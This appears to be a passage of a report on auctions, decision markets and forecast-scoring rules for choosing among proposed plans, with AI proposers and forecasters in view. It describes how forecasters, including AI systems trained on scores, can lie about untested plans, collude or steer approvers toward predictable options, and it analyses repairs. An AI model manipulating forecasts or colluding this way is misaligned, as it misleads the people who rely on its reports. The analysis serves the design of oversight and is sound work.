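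In other equilibria, a worse plan wins. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bidders who value an item at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The bidder who values it less wins and pays nothing, while its rival would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing only its own bid, so this is an equilibrium. Similarly, if B's proposer bids 1 and A's proposer bids 0, B wins at the reserve price and its proposer gains 0.1. This equilibrium is fragile, because B's proposer would lose money if A's proposer returned to bidding 0.5.

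Learning algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) discusses simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which two sellers repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, a method that estimates each action's present and future reward. The sellers usually gained about 70 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. Later work found similar collusion among commercial language models.

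Nisan and Zerah prove that a large class of learning agents can't collude in this market. These agents learn to stop using any action that has almost always done worse than some other action. Each one cuts its price whenever that raises its immediate profit, until prices fall close to the competitive level. Q-learning agents can avoid this because they learn that a price cut today leads to lower profits later. Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to be able to collude for the same reason.

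This suggests training proposers to care only about the current auction, but the proof would not rule out the bad equilibrium in a second-price auction. When B's proposer bids 1, A's proposer earns nothing whether it bids 0 or 0.5, so an agent of this class has no reason to raise its bid from 0.

Having more bidders should make collusion harder. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews theory and laboratory experiments showing that collusion is harder to sustain among more firms, although most research on pricing algorithms has looked at only two sellers.

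### Proposers that cannot pay

A second-price auction deters bad plans only if the winner can bear a loss. Suppose B's proposer has no money, so the approver can collect the price only out of a successful outcome. If the proposer outbids A, it receives 1 and pays 0.5 when the plan succeeds, and pays nothing when the plan fails. Its expected pay is 0.15 instead of $-0.2$, so it has an incentive to outbid the better plan. Outbidding A stops being profitable once B's proposer has about 0.21 to lose.

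The approver could demand payment in advance and refuse bids that a proposer can't cover. But then a proposer's wealth affects which plan wins. If A's proposer had only 0.25, it could bid at most 0.25, and B's proposer would win by bidding 0.3. The problem is smaller when the pay is a training reward, because a developer can make the reward negative.

Selling a smaller fraction of the outcome also makes losses easier to bear. With 10 percent for sale, B's proposer needs to be able to lose only about 0.021. But a smaller fraction makes the auction more sensitive to any interest a proposer has in the decision itself. The forum post points out that decision auctions assume bidders care only about the payout. With 10 percent for sale, A's proposer bids 0.05, and B's proposer bids 0.03 plus whatever it would privately gain if plan B went ahead. A private gain of more than 0.02 is enough for B's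 proposer to win. The approver then expects 0.32, including the price, instead of 0.48. If the whole outcome were for sale, the private gain would have to be more than 0.2, and the winner would pay the approver 0.5.

### When everyone is guessing

The analysis so far assumes that each proposer knows its own plan's chance of success. In practice, several proposers may be estimating the same unknown value, and the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. Economists call the resulting losses the *winner's curse*.

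Suppose several proposers offer the same plan, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Their estimates are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and each proposer bids its estimate. Ignoring the reserve price, the winner pays the second-highest bid. With three proposers, that bid averages 0.3, so the winner breaks even on average. With nine, it averages 0.42, so the winner loses 0.12 on average.

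Overbidding can also lead the approver to accept a plan worth less than the status quo. If the status quo is worth 0.4, the approver should reject this plan, yet at least one of two proposers would bid more than 0.4 about 44 percent of the time. Adding bidders makes collusion harder but raises that chance, to about 92 percent with nine proposers. If the approver has sold the whole outcome, the winner bears the loss, but if it has sold only a tenth, the approver bears most of it.

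A careful bidder avoids this by asking what it would estimate if it knew it had won. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an experiment by Avery and Kagel (1997) in which two bidders each saw one number drawn uniformly between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two numbers. A bidder who saw $x$ and ignored what winning would reveal would add the other number's average, 2.5, and bid $x+2.5$. The equilibrium bid is $2x$. If both bidders use the same rule, the one who sees $x$ wins only when the other number is lower, and when the two numbers are equal, the item is worth $2x$.

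Inexperienced bidders came close to the naive rule, bidding about $1.13x+2.64$. Experienced bidders bid $1.34x+1.99$, which is closer to the equilibrium but still far from it. When both bidders follow the naive rule, the winner's profit is its own number minus 2.5. The winner then loses money in a quarter of auctions and earns 0.5 on average, half of what it would earn in equilibrium.

Language models are also subject to the winner's curse. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, all well behind today's best. In auctions of a common unknown value, every model had a stronger winner's curse when the winner paid its own bid (first-price) than when it paid the second-highest bid (second-price). People show the same pattern in the researchers' reconstruction of earlier experiments,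 where bids missed the theoretical prediction by 47.6 percent of the average predicted bid in first-price auctions and by 18.2 percent in second-price auctions. This favors the second-price auction, although the winner's curse remains there too.

When bidders knew their own values, GPT-5-mini's bids almost exactly matched the theoretical recommendation. In second-price auctions, three of the other models mostly bid too little and one bid too much. A proposer that bids less than its plan is worth can lose to a worse plan, so underbidding can also harm the approver.

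### Auctions among learning agents

An overconfident proposer can win a decision auction, but it bears the resulting loss. If B's proposer believes its plan has a 60 percent chance, it bids 0.6, pays 0.5 and loses 0.2 on average. Over repeated auctions, these losses can drive it out.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a theoretical decision maker built on this principle. It faces a long series of decisions. In each one, computer programs called hypotheses recommend options and promise a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its remaining wealth if that is less. The decision maker follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

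A hypothesis that promises 0.6 and delivers 0.3 loses 0.3 on average each time it wins. If it started with a wealth of 3 and had no other income, it could outbid an honest promise of 0.5 about nine times before running low. The decision maker also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, to give unlucky ones another chance. The total paid per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit. A rejected hypothesis that keeps making higher promises is therefore tested repeatedly, though bad ones win less and less often.

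Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the decision maker's average overestimate of its rewards disappears in the long run. If one option pays a certain average reward, and some hypothesis can efficiently identify the option and calculate that average, the decision maker eventually earns at least as much on average. They don't show how long this takes or test whether self-interested bidders would be honest. The winner pays its own bid, which would tempt a strategic bidder to bid low, but the hypotheses are fixed programs that bid what they promise. The result shows that an auction among bidders with limited wealth can eliminate overconfidence if the decision maker can tolerate many mistakes.

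Chang and colleagues ran experiments with agents that learn to bid for their own profit. Each agent can perform one action, and the agents bid at every step for the right to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid. It receives any reward from its action, plus a payment from the next step's winner for the situation that action created. An agent can therefore profit from an action whose reward comes only later. Chang and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid the total future reward that its action makes possible.

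They also gave every agent a copy that can perform the same action. An agent and its copy value winning equally, so in this equilibrium the winner pays its full bid. In the two-plan example, a copy of A's proposer would also bid 0.5, so the winner would pay 0.5 and make no profit. The copy would also protect the approver if A's original proposer gave up and bid 0, since B's proposer would still have to pay 0.5 to win. But this works only if an agent and its copy compete, and if they colluded they could bring the price back down to 0.3.

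In the simplest experiment, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers randomly left some agents out of each round so that every agent had a chance to win and learn what its action was worth. Agents with copies learned to bid closest to these values and made the best choices overall, compared with agents in a second-price auction without copies, agents that paid their own bids, and agents that paid nothing to win.

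Copies mattered more in a task where the agents had to move along a chain of positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. Without copies, they failed to find the best route. Even with copies, in one version of the auction the agent that moved away from the goal learned to outbid the one that moved toward it. This happened because that version paid each winner the next step's highest bid but charged the next winner only the second-highest.

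In a harder task, the agents chose how to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits so that an existing program could recognize them. They succeeded about 93 percent of the time. None of these agents could argue for its action, and the environment supplied the rewards automatically, so the experiments don't show how an auction would work when proposers can also try to influence how the approver assesses the outcome.

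## Scoring only the forecast for the plan that is carried out

Common shares and auctions pay for results, so the approver has to measure how good each result is. Scoring forecasts avoids this. The proposer submits a conditional forecast for each plan and is paid only for the accuracy of its forecast for the chosen plan. A proposer that gave its plan a 30 percent chance of success earns as much when the plan fails as one that gave its plan a 70 percent chance earns when that plan succeeds. The proposer therefore seems to have no reason to care which plan the approver picks.

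*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why this could matter for AI safety. One proposal, *Oracle AI*, would restrict highly capable systems to making predictions. If the scoring rule is *symmetric*, meaning it treats all results alike, nobody has to specify how good or bad each result would be, which is notoriously hard to do.

Conditional forecasts also solve a problem with ordinary forecasts, which can change the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low and makes the forecast wrong. Sometimes every possible ordinary forecast would be wrong for this reason. A pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can still be correct, as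 long as the forecasts affect cases only through the policy makers' choice.

But the forecaster influences which of the two forecasts the result will test.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. A *decision market* is a set of prediction markets, one for each option, and the decision maker uses their prices as advice. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates his first post about decision markets to April 1996, and he published an article on them in 1999.

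In *Futarchy*, an interview with Hanania, Hanson describes how a company's board could use two markets to decide whether to keep its chief executive. Traders in one market estimate what the company will be worth if the chief executive stays until the end of the quarter, and traders in the other estimate what it will be worth if the chief executive leaves. The board compares the two prices and decides. The organizers then cancel all trades in the market for the option the board rejected.

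Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, describe a way to run such markets with a scoring rule. The market keeps one current forecast, which anyone can change. A trader who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Traders therefore profit by improving the forecast and lose money by making it worse.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm analyzed the incentives that canceled bets create, which Hanson's 1999 article hadn't done. They found that a forecaster can profit by lying.

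### Lying about the plan that nobody will test

Othman and Sandholm's example, which Hudson retells, has one forecaster and two options, the first with a 0.5 probability of success and the second with 0.25. The approver picks the option with the higher reported chance of success. The forecaster's pay follows the *logarithmic score*, another strictly proper rule. Suppose it receives 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that occurred.

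An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25, and the approver picks the first option. Whether it succeeds or fails, the forecaster gave that result a probability of 0.5, so it earns

$$1+\log_{10}0.5\approx0.70.$$

Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.2 for the first option and remains honest about the second. The approver picks the second option, and the forecaster expects

$$1+0.25\log_{10}0.25+0.75\log_{10}0.75\approx0.756.$$

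The forecaster gains about 0.06 by understating the better option's chance of success, and the approver's chance of success falls by half. The false forecast is never scored, because the approver never tries that option. Boeken and colleagues get the same result with the Brier score. They compare it to a traffic forecaster who predicts a terrible jam on a highway where jams are hard to predict. All the drivers take another road, where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster earns a high score there.

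An approver who checks the forecaster's past accuracy won't discover this. If the forecaster repeats the trick many times, the carried-out options that it rated at 25 percent will succeed 25 percent of the time. Its record will look perfect because the false forecasts are never scored.

The incentive is a little different in a decision market, where traders earn money by improving on the current forecast. Chen and colleagues return to their example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic score, which for two outcomes amounts to $1-2(r-x)^2$. If the current forecast is $q$ and the expert replaces it with its true belief $p$, its expected profit is

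$$2(q-p)^2.$$

An honest expert lowers the forecast for solar from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaves wind at 2/5. The company then invests in wind, and the market cancels the expert's trade on solar. The expert didn't change the forecast for wind, so the expert earns 0. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. The market cancels the false forecast for wind, and the expert earns $2(2/3-1/3)^2=2/9$ for correcting solar. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

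The expert's honest news about solar was valuable because the company would otherwise have chosen solar. But the market pays nothing for it, because when the company responds by rejecting solar, the market cancels the trade that revealed the news. An expert who discovers that the leading plan is overrated can profit from that discovery only if the company carries out the plan anyway.

The trick works only for the expert who trades last. If another expert who also believed wind had a 2/5 chance could trade afterward, it could raise the forecast for wind from 0 back to 2/5 and expect to earn $2(2/5)^2=0.32$. The company would then invest in wind, and the first expert would lose 0.32 on average for having lowered the forecast.

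### The pull toward predictable plans

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster prefers the second option because its result is easier to predict. Every strictly proper scoring rule creates some preference of this kind. Suppose the rule pays $S(r,1)$ for reporting $r$ if the plan succeeds and $S(r,0)$ if it fails. When the true probability of success is $p$, the expected pay is

$$p\,S(r,1)+(1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

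For any fixed report, expected pay is a straight line in $p$. An honest forecaster uses the report that pays the most at each value of $p$, so its expected pay, $G(p)$, follows the highest of these lines. Under a strictly proper rule, a different line is highest at each value of $p$, so $G$ is *strictly convex*, which means it curves upward everywhere. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends this classic result to forecasts that guide decisions.

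A strictly convex function has the same value at no more than two probabilities, so an honest forecaster can't be indifferent among three plans with different chances of success, and will be indifferent between two only by coincidence.

For the payment of 1 minus the squared error, $G(p)=1-p(1-p)$. In the example with plans A and B, a single forecaster who reports on every option faces these payments:

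| Choice | Approver's chance of success | Forecaster's expected pay if honest about that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Plan B | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Status quo | 0.2 | 0.84 |

The forecaster ranks the options in the reverse order of the approver. It does best by reporting, for example, 0.1 for both plans and its honest forecast of 0.2 for the status quo. If the approver believes these forecasts, the forecaster gains 0.09 and the approver loses 0.3. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to persuade, even though its pay doesn't depend on whether anything succeeds. Reducing all payments to a tenth would shrink the gain to 0.009, but a forecaster with no other interests would still report the same forecasts.

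The status quo scores best because the forecaster can safely predict that it will fail. If every option is more likely to succeed than to fail, the same rule favors the best one. A plan with a 90 percent chance of success scores 0.91, compared with 0.79 for a plan with a 70 percent chance. The danger is therefore greatest when the best plan is a gamble, as ambitious projects often are. When there are more than two possible results, the forecaster prefers a plan that reliably produces a mediocre result to one that could end anywhere from disaster to triumph.

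Hudson mentions an extreme version of this concern, which is that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones. A forecaster who can only report on a list of plans can't cause an outcome that none of those plans would produce, so the possible damage depends on which plans are listed.

In these examples, the forecaster tells the truth about the plan that the approver carries out. Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster can sometimes score higher by lying about that plan too. Suppose the approver knows from earlier trials that one plan succeeds 40 percent of the time, so the forecaster can't convince it that the chance is lower. Another plan succeeds 10 percent of the time, but only the forecaster knows this. If the forecaster is honest, the approver picks the first plan and the forecaster's expected score is 0.76. If it claims 41 percent for the second plan, the approver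 picks that one. The exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 0.10, but the score is still about 0.81 because the second plan is so likely to fail. This lie would eventually show up in the forecaster's record.

Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the forecast can influence the choice at all, no standard strictly proper rule guarantees an honest forecast even for the option the approver chooses.

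### What a rejected proposer earns

So far, one forecaster has reported on every option and always received a score for one of them. Adding a constant to all of its scores would not change its incentives. But if each proposer forecasts only its own plan and earns nothing when the approver rejects it, the constant determines whether proposers want their plans approved.

Chen and Kash note that the quadratic and logarithmic scores remain strictly proper whatever constant is added. Boeken and colleagues, for example, write the Brier score as a penalty, $-(r-x)^2$, without adding 1. For a forecaster who is sure to be scored, this makes no difference to the best report. For two rival proposers, it makes a large difference:

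| Constant added to the penalty | A's proposer expects if chosen | B's proposer expects if chosen | Who wants to be chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.21 | Neither |
| 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Only B's proposer |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | Both |

With no constant, each proposer does best by getting its plan rejected. The proposers of A and B can each report a chance of 0 for their own plan. An approver who believes them keeps the status quo and loses 0.3. The logarithmic score in its usual form has the same effect, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

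With a constant of 1, both proposers gain from approval, so they have a reason to exaggerate. If A's proposer reports an honest 0.5, B's can win by reporting 0.51. Exaggerating lowers B's proposer's expected score by only about 0.04, to 0.75, whereas it would get nothing if its plan weren't picked. A's proposer then has a reason to claim 0.52, and so on. Neither has a reason to stop before 1, because even a proposer that claims certainty has a positive expected score if the approver picks its plan.

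When a proposer reports 1, its payment of $1-(1-x)^2$ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. A share of the outcome, paid only if the plan is chosen, would pay the same. If the approver trusts the highest forecast, competition pushes proposers to report 1, so the accuracy score pays the same as the scheme it was supposed to replace, and the forecasts no longer distinguish A from B.

Changing the constant can't fix this. B's result is easier to predict than A's, so any constant that gives A's proposer an incentive to seek approval gives B's proposer a stronger one. Giving rejected proposers a fixed reward doesn't help either, because it affects incentives the same way as lowering the constant.

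### Why no formula makes every forecast honest

If the approver's choice is *deterministic*, meaning that the reports determine it with no element of chance, no payment formula can strictly reward honesty about every option. This is true even if the payment depends on everything the forecaster reports, including its forecasts for the plans that the approver rejects.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that A's chance is 0.5, but the first believes that B's is 0.3 and the second believes that it is 0.1. Call their honest reports $R_1$ and $R_2$. The approver picks A after either report.

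Let $\pi(R)$ be the expected pay from submitting report $R$ when A's chance is 0.5. Only A's result will affect the payment, and the forecasters agree about A, so $\pi(R_1)$ is the same for both of them, and so is $\pi(R_2)$. Honesty is strictly best for the first forecaster only if $\pi(R_1)>\pi(R_2)$, and for the second only if $\pi(R_2)>\pi(R_1)$, so no formula can make it strictly best for both.

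Chen and colleagues use essentially this argument to show that strict honesty in a decision market requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. They compare the approver to an overworked teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. Students who know the assistant will never grade a certain question have no reason to work on it.

An approver could find the best plan using a rule that strictly rewards honesty about the chosen plan and merely gives the forecaster nothing to gain by lying about the others. Chen and Kash call such a rule *quasi-strictly proper*. But Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper for a single forecaster if the approver always picks the plan with the best forecast.

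The curve $G$ helps explain this. If the rule treats success and failure alike, an honest forecaster expects the same pay from a plan with a 30 percent chance of success as from one with a 70 percent chance. $G$ is therefore symmetric, with its lowest point at 50 percent, so under any such rule the forecaster least wants the approver to choose a plan with an even chance of success. Othman and Sandholm avoided this with an asymmetric rule that pays more when the plan succeeds. Other fixes include choosing a plan at random some of the time or scoring several forecasters against each other.

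### Accurate forecasts that still mislead

Even a forecaster with no wish to influence the decision can mislead an approver who will learn more before choosing. Suppose plan B is certain either to work or to fail, and the approver plans to run a test that reveals which, then carry out B only if it passes. The honest forecast of B's success if it is carried out is then 100 percent, although on today's evidence B has a 30 percent chance of working. An approver who took the forecast at face value and skipped the test would choose B over A and lose 0.2.

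Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, calls this *decision selection bias* and discusses a real market that demonstrated it. Traders bet on two coins, and the organizer would flip only the one with the higher price when the markets closed. One coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. The other had a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always landed tails. Traders knew they would learn which kind it was a day before the markets closed. They bid its price far above the first coin's because a bet on it would probably count only if it was the kind that always landed heads.

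Hanson argues that decision makers can usually avoid this bias by announcing the time of the decision just before they make it and by letting people with inside information trade. Decision makers who might prefer to wait for more information can add waiting as an option. These precautions bring the price closer to the chance of success at the moment of decision, but they don't remove the incentive to lie about an option that nobody will test.

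A forecaster can also mislead by choosing which results to forecast. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* gives the example of an approver deciding whether to replace an old software system. The new one might exceed its target, meet it, have a minor failure or have a major failure, which the approver values at 10, 9, 5 and 0. Given all four probabilities, the approver calculates an average value of 7.6 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one, and so keeps the old one.

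Now suppose the forecaster reports only the total chance of failure, which is 30 percent for the old system and 25 percent for the new one. Both figures are correct, but the new system's failures are mostly major and the old one's are mostly minor. An approver who assumes major and minor failures are equally likely values the old system at 7.1 and the new one at about 7.8, and so replaces the old system. Scoring the forecast against the result wouldn't expose the omission. Under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, the forecaster would even expect a higher score, because broad categories are easier to predict than narrow ones.

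*Decision-Relevant Predictions* proves that no scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to report the simplest set of results that the approver needs. When the approver needs no detail, the least detailed report would have to score highest. The forecaster could then submit the same report to hide something important, and the approver couldn't tell the difference.

### Do people exploit the untested forecast?

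*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports two online experiments that tested the theory. The participants were American workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each round used two urns of 100 balls, and each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls. A computer played the decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball. The participants knew exactly how many black balls each urn held, and traded in a separate market for each urn. If the computer drew from only one urn, the market for the other was canceled.

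The researchers made manipulation as easy as they could. They tested applicants on the rules and excluded nearly half. The trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. In about half of the rounds, the starting prices made it profitable to get the worse urn chosen, and manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

In the first experiment, each participant traded alone for eight rounds. The researchers varied how the computer chose an urn, and measured how often the worse urn ended up with the higher price:

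| How the computer chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| It drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% |
| At random | 85 | 18.9% |
| It favored the higher price but left some chance for the other urn | 134 | 21.5% |
| It always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% |

Participants manipulated prices when it paid to do so. In those rounds, the combined error of the two prices was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and nearly 6 points higher when it always followed the prices. In the other rounds, there was no significant difference.

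Manipulation also changed some decisions. The table understates this effect because it includes rounds in which participants had nothing to gain from manipulation. For rounds in which they could gain, the researchers' estimates imply that the worse urn had the higher price about 27 percent of the time when the computer always followed the prices, and about 19 percent when it drew from both urns. The difference is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Most of the wrong prices were ordinary mistakes, since they were also common among participants with nothing to gain.

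In theory, giving the other urn some chance of being picked should reduce manipulation, but the researchers found no sign of this in the experiment. The computer also picked the worse urn more often, 40.2 percent of the time compared with 21.8 percent when it always followed the prices. The size of this increase depends on how much randomness the computer uses, and the researchers tested only one version.

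In the second experiment, participants traded in pairs with a time limit, so a manipulator risked having the other trader reverse the false price and profit from it. The researchers found no significant difference between pairs whose prices determined the choice and pairs for whom the computer chose at random, and concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The evidence for this is weak. They estimated that letting prices determine the choice reduced the combined price error by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 5, so the data are consistent with an increase as large as the one in the first experiment.

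Teschner and colleagues suggest that most people have a strong habit of moving a price toward what they believe. They were tempted to do the same when they tried out the experiment, even though they knew how to manipulate it. The participants also had little time to learn to manipulate the price, and earned only about $2.50 each. Traders did manipulate prices on the American Civics Exchange, which offered cash prizes for predicting political events. The prizes depended on prices at a monthly deadline, and traders moved those prices just before it, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random closing time.

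These restraints may not protect an approver who relies on a single AI forecaster. No rival can correct its forecasts before the decision, and a system that learns from its scores over thousands of decisions has far more chances than the participants had to discover that understating a plan's prospects can raise its score.

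## Three repairs for forecast scoring

A lone forecaster can profit from lying because the approver tests only the forecast for the chosen plan, and because an honest forecast earns more when the plan's outcome is easier to predict. An approver can remove this incentive by sometimes carrying out the other plans, by scoring forecasters against each other, or by taking the choice of plan away from the forecaster.

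### Carrying out plans at random

Chen and colleagues have the approver read the forecasts, give every plan some chance of being chosen, and then draw one at random. The approver divides the score for the chosen plan's forecast by the chance that plan had, so the forecast for a plan with a 10 percent chance gets ten times the usual score.

Suppose the approver is choosing between plans A and B. It gives a 0.9 chance to whichever plan has the higher forecast and 0.1 to the other. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores that the forecaster expects for its two forecasts, an honest forecaster expects

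$$0.9\times\frac{s_A}{0.9}+0.1\times\frac{s_B}{0.1}=s_A+s_B.$$

The chances cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the approver carried out both plans and scored both forecasts. It gains nothing by changing which plan is the favorite. The table compares honesty with a lie that makes B the favorite:

| Reports for A and B | Chances of A and B | Expected pay, ordinary score | Expected pay, reweighted score |
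|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 (honest) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.754 | 1.54 |
| 0.29 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.782 | 1.50 |

With ordinary scores, the lie still pays, so randomness alone is not enough. The approver also has to reweight the scores.

Reweighting also helps when rival proposers each forecast only their own plan. The expected score for B's proposer is 0.79 whether B has a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of being chosen. The proposer therefore has no reason to exaggerate to make B the favorite, whatever constant the approver adds to the score.

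This repair requires the approver to sometimes carry out the worse plan, which in the example lowers the expected success rate from 0.5 to 0.48. The approver can shrink this loss by giving B a smaller chance, as long as the chance stays above zero. As B's chance falls, the multiplier rises just enough to keep the average penalty for lying about B the same. If B has no chance of being carried out, its forecast is never scored, and the forecaster can say anything about it. Chen and colleagues found some exceptions to this requirement for a single forecaster, but they are too fragile to be useful, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts would require every plan to have a chance again.

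The forecaster doesn't need to know the chances in advance. The approver can read the forecasts first and then pick any chances above zero, as long as the forecaster trusts it to do so.

### The cost of rare tests

Although the average penalty for lying stays the same, it arrives less often and in larger amounts. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.6 for B instead of 0.3, which costs it 0.09 per decision on average. The last column of this table gives the number of decisions needed before that average loss is twice its standard error, a rough measure of when the loss stands out from luck:

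| Chance of B | Success lost by the approver | Multiplier on B's score | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | about 410 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 100 | about 4,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1,000 | about 41,000 |

In every row, the approver has to carry out B about 41 times. Hudson makes the same objection for machine learning, where the amount of training data needed grows without limit as the chances shrink. The larger multipliers also make the forecaster's pay riskier, which matters if the forecaster dislikes risk.

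Some plans are too dangerous to test. If a plan would do the approver 1,000 times as much harm as a success would do good, giving it a 0.001 chance of being chosen creates an expected loss of 1, twice the value of plan A. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to risk such plans may not be credible. A forecaster who expects the approver to back out can lie about a dangerous plan without penalty. It can also describe a good plan as a disaster, so that the approver refuses to include it in the draw.

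Proposers can gain by persuading the approver to ignore the draw. If scores include a constant of 1, B's proposer expects 7.9 when the draw picks B and nothing when it picks A, so it would profit greatly from persuading the approver to carry out B anyway. Without the constant, it expects to lose 2.1 when the draw picks B, so it would gain from persuading the approver to call the plan off. An approver who uses this repair should let a machine make the draw and not listen to anyone afterward.

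### Random choice in a decision market

Reweighting also repairs the solar and wind decision market, where the last expert earned nothing for correcting solar's inflated forecast and could profit by lying about wind.

Suppose the company now chooses the favorite with a 0.9 chance and divides the profit on a trade by the chance of choosing the option it concerns. After the expert lowers solar's forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, solar has only a 0.1 chance of being chosen, but the expert's profit on it is ten times as large, so the expert expects to earn 2/9 for reporting the bad news. Claiming that wind has no chance would not increase that profit and would lose the expert 0.32. The guarantee covers only single trades, so an expert who trades more than once might still mislead the others early on and profit later by correcting them.

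In most real markets, people trade contracts instead of submitting forecasts to be scored. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a decision market that uses contracts. Each contract pays out only if the approver carries out a particular plan and a particular result follows. If the plan's chance of being chosen was $\phi$, each winning contract pays $1/\phi$ dollars. Traders get no refund for contracts on rejected plans. Their expected profit is the same as under reweighted scores, but different people bear the risks.

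In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, a trader starts with even odds on two plans, raises one result of the first plan to 0.88, and raises one result of the second to 0.73. If the first plan has a 0.1 chance, their formulas give these worst cases:

| Market type | Trader's worst loss | Market organizer's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted scores | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| Contracts | 2.1 | 17.9 |

With contracts, traders can't lose more than they paid, so the organizer doesn't have to collect debts. But the organizer can't know in advance the most it could lose, since traders may buy any number of contracts on an unlikely plan. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying outside insurers to take on this risk, which would let the approver choose the favorite more often. Insurance doesn't help with a plan that is too dangerous to carry out.

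### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's repair lets the approver always carry out the best plan. Two or more forecasters report on every option, and each one's pay is its own score minus the average score of the others on the same plan. If there are $n$ forecasters, and forecaster $i$ reported $r_i$ for the plan that the approver carried out, its pay is

$$S_i=s(r_i,x)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(r_j,x),$$

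where $s$ is a strictly proper scoring rule and $x$ is the result. The payments are *zero-sum*, meaning that they always add up to zero. With two forecasters and the Brier score, forecaster 1 expects

$$(r_2-p)^2-(r_1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the plan's true chance of success. The term $p(1-p)$, which made a lone forecaster prefer predictable plans, has disappeared. A predictable plan raises both forecasters' scores by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it.

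When the forecasters disagree, the approver follows what Hudson calls an *optimistic* rule. It believes the more favorable forecast for each plan, then carries out the plan that looks best. Suppose forecaster 2 is honest and forecaster 1 tries the lie that worked for a lone forecaster, reporting 0.1 for both A and B and 0.2 for the status quo. The approver believes forecaster 2's forecast of 0.5 for A and carries out A. Forecaster 1 loses 0.16 and forecaster 2 gains 0.16. If forecaster 1 instead reports 0.6 for B, the approver carries out B, but forecaster 1 loses 0.09 to forecaster 2.

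Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit where one type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. A lone forecaster scores highest by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster scores well because its 90 percent forecast for patients without extra care is accurate. Under zero-sum scoring, an honest rival would report 20 percent and the hospital would provide the care. With the Brier score, a forecaster who had claimed 91 percent would lose about 0.50 to that rival on average.

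### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Under that assumption, in every equilibrium the approver carries out the best plan and every forecaster is honest about it.

The proof relies on the fact that an honest forecaster never expects to lose, because nobody can expect a better score on any plan. Everyone can therefore expect at least zero by reporting honestly, and since the payments add up to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. Suppose someone exaggerates a worse plan enough to get it chosen. Another forecaster can report honestly on that plan without changing the choice, because the approver believes the highest forecast. That forecaster then expects a profit, so this can't be an equilibrium. If someone instead understates the best plan, a rival can report its true chance of success, get it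 chosen, and profit.

The optimistic rule matters for the second step. If the approver believed the lower forecast, both forecasters could report 0 for A and 0.3 for B. Neither forecaster alone could get A chosen by telling the truth, so the approver would keep choosing B. Averaging the forecasts works for two forecasters if the approver cares about expected value. If both report 0.1 for A, either one can raise A's average just above B's 0.3 by reporting 0.51 instead, and earn almost 0.16. In a larger group, one forecaster may be unable to move the average enough. The approver can also pick one forecaster at random and follow its forecasts.

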